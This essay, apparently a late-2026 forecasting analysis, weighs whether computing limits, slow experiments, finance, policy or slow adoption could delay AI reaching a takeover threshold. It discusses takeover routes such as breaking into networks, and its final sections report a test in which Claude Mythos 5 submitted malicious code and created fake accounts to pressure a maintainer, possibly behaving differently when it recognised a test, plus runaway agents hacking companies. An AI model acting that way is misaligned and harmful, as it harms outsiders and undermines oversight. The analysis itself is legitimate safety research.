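| Lasting learning | Doubtful, since it may delay disruption more | Unknown | Partly, since developers can retrain models | Probably | Unknown; one new method could end it |
| Work no computer can check | Only if hacking is not enough for a takeover | Partly | Unknown; AI graders might help | Probably | Possibly |
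| Physical skill | Only if a takeover needs robots | Partly, since real trials take time | No, AI research can mostly do without it | Probably | Most likely of the four |

None of the four weaknesses clearly meets every condition, but several together would be a stronger obstacle than any one alone. An AI with poor judgement, no lasting memory of its work and no way to do physical tasks would find a takeover much harder than one with only the last problem. However, the weaknesses may also disappear together, if better judgement lets AI researchers solve the rest.

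### Could self-improvement fade without hitting a wall?

Lambert and Naam, the two most detailed sceptics of 2026, doubt that AI's improvements will build on one another strongly enough to cause an explosion, though they do not think AI is about to stop improving.

Lambert writes that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to lead to a larger one, and the process not to lose efficiency. He thinks losses will build up. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents, but few people can find useful daily work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. He expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. He also recalls that AutoML, software that was supposed to design AI models automatically, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

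He therefore predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, but will still bring "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. In October, he updated this view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems in a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but he does not think this will make the models dramatically different in kind.

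*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) suggests that progress would be somewhere between steady and explosive. Each new generation of agents makes some advances without help, like someone picking the apples within reach, and then gets less and less from further effort. A company should spend on agents first and go back to human researchers when the two give equal returns, until a stronger generation arrives. Progress would therefore come in bursts, with slower periods between generations.

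Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, puts a number on the doubt. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to keep itself going, even if AI did all the research. One simple way to picture this is to suppose that every improvement in AI leads to another one a fifth as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25

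The loop adds 25% to the original gain and then fades. If each improvement produces another only a tenth as large, the loop adds about 11%. The loop would keep going only if each improvement produced another at least as large.

Naam's other reasons include the gap between benchmarks and real research, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published an estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. This weakens his case but does not refute it, because a large one-off boost from AI could double the pace even if the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

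If Lambert or Naam is right, steady progress could produce an intermediate period of several years even without a roadblock, which is a problem for the two-outcome view. Both expect AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, so that period might still end fairly soon. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided about the explosion but thinks AI will look "godlike" by 2040 either way.

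### How have earlier predictions of a wall turned out?

People have announced limits to AI progress before, and several of their predictions were specific enough to check.

In 2023, Ramani and Wang cited a forecast that high-quality text for training language models might run out by 2026. Developers hoped to get more out of the same data or to generate artificial data, but Ramani and Wang thought neither solution was close to complete. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a problem and needs less new human writing. In 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

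Ramani and Wang also quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis on an "AI brick wall". Using ten times as much computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware, which the firm called impractical. In March 2026, Lambert described the industry as still massively increasing its training compute.

After reports in late 2024 of diminishing returns from larger models, developers made further gains by training models to reason before answering. Lambert counts this as one of several successive sources of progress in the field, after the increase in model size that produced GPT-4 in 2023.

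These failures are good reason to distrust the next prediction of a wall. If the previous *n* predictions of a certain type were all wrong, Laplace's rule of succession, a rough rule from probability theory, estimates the chance that the next one will be right as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 20% after three failures and about 8% after ten. But the rule assumes that the predictions are alike and that nobody picked the examples because they failed, and neither is true here.

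There are other reasons not to treat the record as proof. It would take only one lasting roadblock to stop progress, and predictions of it would look mistaken until it appeared. Getting past each earlier roadblock also depended on someone finding a new method in time. The most recent method relied heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it helps least with the work that AI still does badly. And some pessimistic predictions have held up well. More than thirty years after Pinker's remark, AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but robots that fold laundry at human speed are still only a forecast.

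### Why do Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree?

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it at more than 50%. They explained why their estimates differ so much in a discussion that Patel published on 27 November.

Erdil traces the gap to the *software-only singularity*, another name for a software intelligence explosion, which might fit ten years of progress into about six months. He does not think the evidence is strong enough to be very confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years.

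Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing, but he expects this and similar limitations to "melt away" once AI is doing the research. He therefore thinks they fail the second of the five conditions, because they will not resist research by AI. He thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years if the companies do not slow down substantially.

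The forecasts are closer than they sound, as both men agree. An explosion of this sort requires AI to automate its own research and progress to accelerate sharply afterwards, and moderate doubts about each step are enough to turn one forecast into the other. In an invented example, someone who gives the first step an 80% chance of happening in time, and the second a 70% chance if the first happens, gets 56% overall. Someone who puts them at 50% and 40% gets 20%.

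Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, falls between them on timing. He gives slightly less than even odds that AI able to take over AI research will exist in 2027. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have overreacted to METR's report and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

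Neither forecaster in Patel's discussion names an obstacle that he expects to stop AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for an intermediate period, but he chose that date because he doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. He still thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. Success at either would weaken the case that learning or physical skill is a lasting obstacle, but it would be little evidence about research judgement. A better test of that is whether any model can meet Epoch's employee standard on a research task.

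## Could computing power, experiments, money or politics be the roadblock?

AI could have every skill a researcher needs and still have to wait for chips, laboratory results, money or permission. Making a model cleverer would not by itself remove these obstacles, so they might last longer than a missing skill would.

### Would AI researchers run out of computers?

Machine learning is an experimental science. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

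*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) applies this to METR's findings at Anthropic. A team that works several times faster can prepare its tests in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for time on the chips, and the queue gets longer as the researchers get faster.

Suppose a company gets AI that does 100 times as much research work as its old staff, but no extra computers. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and computing, the company gains nothing, because its computers were already busy. If researchers can partly make up for scarce computers, for instance by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, research speeds up, but by less than 100 times. The table uses the formula from Davidson's takeoff model, with equal weight on labour and equipment. In the formula, ρ controls how well labour can replace equipment. Each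 figure is the speed of research relative to its speed before the AI.

| How well labour replaces computers | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Every value of ρ below zero implies a top speed. A company that reached it would slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

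Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, would cap AI research at about six times its present speed if it applied there too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

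Forethought also points out that chips matter to research only as a means of running experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. But over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so that number fell, and software kept improving anyway.

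That is strong evidence against the top row of the table, but weaker evidence about the middle rows, because researchers' total computing power grew every year. Forethought's own guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could, within a year, have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute.

### What do the estimates say?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaced computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which shows how much companies change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If the elasticity is zero, companies must use the two in fixed proportions. If it is above one, extra labour can keep speeding up research even if the supply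 of computing power never grows.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two measures. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured by raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so computing power and researchers replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero.

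They had only 27 data points and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. That assumption fits badly with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Other estimates disagree too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that research returns fall to about a third when scarce computers are taken into account, which puts *r* below the level at which progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the older estimates may also be too high because some advances, including the transformer, help a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones.

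On the other side, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that anyone who thinks far slower staff would cripple an AI company should also expect a large gain from far faster staff. The post's rough guess is that 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best person and 50 times as fast, would speed up progress about twentyfold.

METR's assessment of Anthropic can support almost any of these positions, because a modest change in one uncertain figure, the speedup in software progress, greatly changes the result. In informal polls, staff reported getting 12 times as much done. If that is right and software progress only doubled, the formula behind the table gives a ρ of about −0.8. Without more computers, research could then never go faster than about 2.3 times its old speed, so Anthropic would already be near its limit. But Cotra thought that software might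 have been improving three times as fast as before, which would give a ρ of about −0.2 and a limit of more than 30 times the old speed.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each extra point on Epoch's index of AI ability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. They published in September, before METR reported the doubling.

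### Could better software make up for scarce chips?

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of computing power would slow AI research, but they expect AI researchers to work around much of this limit. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and end the experiment once the result is clear. Some work, such as building better tools around a finished model, needs few large experiments.

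They also consider whether the months it takes to train a new model could be the roadblock. If AI researchers can improve AI only by training successors, and each run takes two months, they can produce at most six generations a year, however fast they think. They answer that a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a run could take a third as long and still have the effect of ten times as much computing power. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, even an endless series would fit into three months.

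This shows that training time need not be a fixed limit, but efficiency gains used to shorten training runs cannot also be used to improve models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these two aims might conflict, and that every approach that avoids long training runs might fail.

Taking fixed hardware into account, Eth and Davidson cut their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1, so the new range includes a slowdown, but progress could still be fast. Suppose that fully automated research first doubles the quality of software in a month, and that *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still become about 30 times better in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this to today's pace of progress, including the gains from chips and spending, except that it would start from AI that could already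 do all AI research. An obstacle that still allows a year of such progress might not keep AI below the takeover threshold.

The supply of computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Computing power would become a roadblock only if something stopped its growth, and probably only if that happened before AI could do most of its own research.

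### Would a superintelligence have to wait for experiments?

Experiments in the physical world are harder to speed up than experiments on a computer. A new drug takes days or weeks to make and years to test in patients, and even a brilliant chemist has to wait for the results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much intelligence would help.

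In the simulation, an agent looks for useful discoveries in a pool of hypotheses. Many lead nowhere, and the agent can test some only after it has confirmed others. Luuk represents intelligence as β, the chance that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 10% and a superintelligent one 90%. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. If a share *p* of the pool is useful, the agent's chance of picking something useful is

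β + (1 − β) × p

When half the hypotheses in the pool are useful, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 95% of its tests and the ordinary agent on 55%, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries only 1.7 times as fast. When one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, the success rates are about 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent agent is roughly eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, which is 90% divided by 10%.

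Luuk ran each of these scenarios 100 times:

| Scenario | Already known at the start | Useless hypotheses added per real one | Time per test | Advantage of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | None | 1 | 1.8 times |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research | 10% | 9 | 1 | 8.6 times |
| Physical research | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8.9 times |

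When little remained to discover and most guesses were good, superintelligence saved little time. Adding useless hypotheses raised its advantage to 7.5, mainly because the ordinary agent wasted so much effort on them, while the superintelligent agent's steps rose only from 12 to 13. Its advantage was greatest in physical research, but even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in digital research.

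Luuk concludes that people who expect a sudden takeover through new physical technology face a dilemma. Intelligence helps most when there are many wrong approaches to avoid, but in the physical world, ruling those out takes slow experiments. An AI much better than human scientists could therefore still need years to develop the technology.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Luuk fixes the time per test, so a smarter agent cannot design a faster experiment. The limit of nine comes from choosing 10% and 90%, and against an agent with a β of 0.9% the advantage reached 55. The simulated agents also test one hypothesis at a time, while a company could run a thousand robotic laboratories at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between developers, discovery by reasoning alone and the way inventors combine earlier results.

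The argument works best against a takeover that needs something nobody has yet made, such as advanced nanotechnology. It does not apply to one that relies on existing technology, because an AI could break into computer networks, recruit people and take control of weapons that armies already own with few new physical experiments. Luuk agrees that digital routes could be fast, and does not dispute that a capable enough AI could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. Most AI research is also digital. Slow experiments would, however, delay new medicines and materials, so they might hold back AI's visible effects on the world more than its ability to take over.

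### Would a financial crash stop AI progress?

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's bill from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Unless AI revenue becomes vastly larger, the growth in computing power will have to slow within a few years.

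Revenue has grown fast enough so far. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company took in $17 billion that quarter, up about 47% from the previous quarter, when growth had been about 144%. Even at the slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, growing slightly faster than spending on computers. If growth slowed further, investors would have to cover the gap. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that progress had doubled. One possible reason is that adoption lags behind progress.

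Investors may become less willing to fill the gap. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank considers AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the market more likely to spread.

A financial crash would hurt AI companies, but their data centres would still exist. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell or rent out its chips to a rival, perhaps cheaply. The surviving companies would probably buy fewer new chips and might cut back on experiments. Governments that considered AI important for defence could pay for the research themselves.

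It is hard to estimate from the past how much this would slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes that the length of tasks AI can complete and the computing power used for research and training have both grown exponentially. Because they grew together, past data don't show what would happen to one without the other. If growth in computing power accounts for half of all progress, and software kept improving at its old rate, a freeze on new chips would halve the pace, so capability thresholds four years apart would become eight years apart. If better software also depends on having more chips, the delay would be longer.

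The effect of a financial crash would also depend on its timing. A crash in 2027 could interrupt the automation of AI research and add several years to the window. After full automation, better software alone might still improve AI a great deal on the chips companies already had. A crash would therefore be much more likely to delay progress than to stop it, and the delay would probably end when investors or governments saw a new reason to spend.

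Electricity is a different kind of limit, because power stations and transmission lines take time to build however much money is available. Anthropic lists grid expansion, chip manufacturing and the speed of connections between chips among the things that might hold AI back. It also mentions a sudden loss of chips or electricity. Such a loss could stop training almost at once, but ordinary shortages would only limit how many new data centres companies could run. Developers could also build where power was easier to get, and more efficient software would let them do more with the same amount of power.

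### Could people build the roadblock themselves?

People could also stop AI on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa reports that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but so far nobody has met that condition.

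Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He told Patel that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. A company that saw its models going wrong could not then slow down safely, because whoever had stolen them could carry on.

Christiano's proposal targets the right part of the process, because a limit on chips alone would still let AI improve its own software. Eth and Davidson warn that anyone planning a pause around the time of full automation should expect perhaps another year of progress at today's rate, even with no new hardware. But an algorithmic pause is harder to police than a limit on chips, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, while a better training method may be a few pages of text.

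An algorithmic pause would also be temporary by design, since the companies could resume once they had secured their models.

Anthropic says a wider agreement to pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. A developer that secretly carried on could gain a decisive lead. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to verify similar promises under the treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that the methods and trust behind such agreements took decades to build.

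A looser form of control might come about without a treaty. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could respond to AI as they did to Covid, imposing restrictions when progress seemed too fast and lifting them when the danger seemed to have passed. Progress might then be fairly steady even though the underlying feedback was explosive. This would work only if people noticed each acceleration in time, and the public usually sees new models months after the companies do.

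Governments could also lengthen the window without slowing AI, by making a takeover harder. Luuk recommends separate human approval for the most dangerous actions, with physical keys or compulsory delays. When the simulation added slow approvals to ten important steps in digital research, the advantage of superintelligence fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A superintelligent agent wastes hardly any time on bad ideas, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval than an ordinary agent does. These barriers would do little against an AI that could bypass them, and companies have a commercial reason to remove them.

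### How well do these obstacles meet the five conditions?

The table's entries are judgements about the evidence up to December 2026. The last row assumes an agreement that does not yet exist.

| Obstacle | Holds AI between the thresholds? | Resists research by AI? | Leaves no way round? | Affects all developers? | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in computing power | Possibly, if it comes before full automation | Partly, since factories take years to build | No, better software needs fewer chips | Only if the shortage is worldwide | Doubtful |
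| Slow physical experiments | Only if a takeover needs new technology | Mostly | No, digital routes avoid them | Yes | Yes |
| Financial crash | Possibly, with the right timing | Partly | No, governments or richer firms could pay | Unevenly | Probably a few years |
| Shortage of electricity | Possibly | Partly | Partly, developers can build elsewhere | Unevenly | Several years |
| Verified international halt | Yes, with the right timing | Yes, if it covers research by AI | Only if it covers software as well as chips | Only if every leading country joins | As long as governments enforce it |

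Only a verified halt could meet all five conditions, because people could design it to do so. It also depends more on human cooperation than the other roadblocks do, and as of December 2026 the companies that say they would accept a halt are still racing each other.

The other obstacles could make a halt easier to reach. If chips and electricity were scarce, inspectors would have fewer data centres to watch, and if investors had lost money, companies would give up less by stopping. But the halt would still have to come at the right time. If it came too early, AI would be too weak to disrupt much. If it came after AI had crossed the takeover threshold, misaligned systems might be able to resist it.

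## Is the world already in an intermediate period?

A long intermediate period might happen without a halt or any other roadblock if society takes decades to put AI to use. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Knight Columbia, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform the economy, but slowly, and that people can stay in control of it. They describe this as their median expectation and say they could be wrong.

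### Why would AI take decades to spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method (such as the large language model), building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so methods can improve suddenly without the economy changing suddenly.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor drew on a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds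 of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the condition.

Habits also change slowly where the stakes are lower. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if that share hypothetically doubled every year, it would not reach half of all working hours until mid-2028 from the high figure, or spring 2031 from the low one. People may also have to reorganise their work before AI helps them much. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

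Building the products can be slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but that took more than two decades, because companies could not put thousands of unreliable cars on public roads just to learn from their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They see AI's benefits and risks as coming mainly from deployment. If they are right, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled is weak evidence of how soon the rest of the world will change.

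### Does slow adoption protect anyone from a laboratory?

The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that the keenest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask what they have missed. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

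These surveys count users, not hours, so they don't measure how much of the work AI does. And a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. The reply is more convincing on self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed reflect how much data today's AI requires. Future AI may require much less.

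The question of takeover depends most on who has to adopt AI. AI Futures is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. Adoption lag matters much less at AI companies, because they face little regulation and their staff are very good at using AI. AI could speed up its own development while hospitals and schools were still piloting it. Slow adoption elsewhere would then only shorten the intermediate period.

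Both sides can therefore cite the same facts about hospitals. They disagree about whether an AI can seize power that nobody has given it. If it can misuse only the access its customers give it, cautious customers are fairly safe, and slow adoption pushes the takeover threshold further away. If it can break into computer systems and recruit people, an electricity company gains little protection by refusing to buy it.

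### Are white-collar jobs disappearing?

The United States has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if earlier growth had continued, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced about 33.4 million such jobs by now, but there are about 31.9 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*.

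White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the 1.5 million-job gap is growth that the old trend predicted but that didn't happen. The researchers say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put the peak in white-collar employment even earlier, in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Few firms could have been replacing office workers with AI by then, or by the following April. Something else probably started the decline, though AI may since have prolonged it.

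The evidence that AI affects people starting their careers is stronger. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) describes research that links graduates' subjects to their jobs and pay. This research strengthens the case that AI is partly responsible for graduates' difficulties, but another explanation is that technology companies have pulled back from their earlier hiring.

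The white-collar sectors also kept producing more while employing fewer people, as they would if AI were doing some of the work. But firms that overhired in 2021 could have cut staff without losing output even if they had no AI.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper for the investment firm Apollo, found a different effect in individual occupations. It used records of Claude usage to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, growth in real wages fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, but the paper detected no effect on employment. The lowest earners lost the most, while top earners saw no significant change. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI mainly threatens well-paid office workers, although the data end before most of 2026's AI progress.

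Employers did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment this year. In a survey of chief financial officers reported by Black Enterprise (2026), 44% expected to cut jobs because of AI. The survey responses implied a loss of about 502,000 jobs across the economy, or 0.4% of the total. That is roughly nine times the 55,000 layoffs that companies had linked to AI the year before, but far fewer than the number of people who change jobs in an ordinary year.

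Even if AI caused the whole gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 1.2% of the 125 million jobs that survey counted. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that large sectors have often shrunk while the wider labour market stayed healthy. The current losses are unusual because these sectors normally lose jobs only in recessions. So far, this is consistent with Karnofsky's view that the economy can absorb a lot of automation as long as people still have other skills worth paying for.

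### Is the economy growing unusually fast?

If AI were already doing a large share of the country's work, output per hour would probably be rising much faster than usual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is not much faster than usual. In December, the Bureau raised the estimate to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

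| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% |
| The year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| The third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity has recovered from a weak decade and is growing at about its long-run average. The quarter in the last row is the best since 2020, so it might be the start of faster growth. But single-quarter figures are unreliable, and the bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%.

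Workers' share of output also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This could happen if companies were replacing staff with AI and keeping the savings, but profits can also rise for other reasons, and the bureau's figures do not separate these causes. Total business output outside farming grew by 2.6% over the year, far below the roughly 19% in Christiano's test.

Someone who expected disruption to show up first in jobs and output would therefore conclude that it has hardly begun. AI's effect on computer security is easier to see.

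### How much has AI changed computer security?

Since Project Glasswing, defenders have struggled more to repair software flaws than to find them, so the number of known flaws is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that known flaws double from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year. If attackers exploit 1% both times, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. But if defenders find most of the new flaws first and repair them in time, the share exploited falls and attacks might not increase.

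In July, AI systems went beyond finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models on a common security exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the AI companies' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

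The attack failed because the project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. If AISI and Anthropic counted the same way, Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs, while all the other models together did so in one run out of 79. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly made the behaviour possible.

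The model may have misunderstood its situation, but that does not fully explain what it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

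AISI also found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have been safer, or they may have been better at recognising a test.

OpenAI's runaway agents, which were hacking other companies by July, were a failure at one of the leading developers rather than in a test that outsiders had set up with the safeguards off. AISI noticed its problem on 28 July and published a report on 4 August, whereas OpenAI, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, took at least two months to begin admitting what had happened.

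Both episodes weaken the idea that AI's risks depend on how quickly people adopt it. The maintainer in AISI's test had not bought Mythos 5 or given it access to anything, and still became its target. But a failed attack is far from a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary precautions worked.

### Do warning shots lead anyone to act?

Both incidents count as warning shots, though neither frightened people enough to meet Alexander's stricter test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported AISI's findings to computer security readers the day after their release. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has described the head of an AI company who expected governments to act only after a disaster.

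People responded, but narrowly. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has improved how it isolates and monitors them. Anthropic investigated its model and published the results on the same day as AISI's findings. These measures make testing safer but do not slow AI development, and Amodei's September call for an industry slowdown has not led to an agreement to slow down.

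Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of how a more costly event can change the rules. Share prices collapsed within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast. So people do not always need a catastrophe before they act. But the crash was public, regulators already had authority over the markets, and the new curbs allowed automated trading to continue. A rule that paused AI research would have to cover companies in several countries, all of which would have something to lose.

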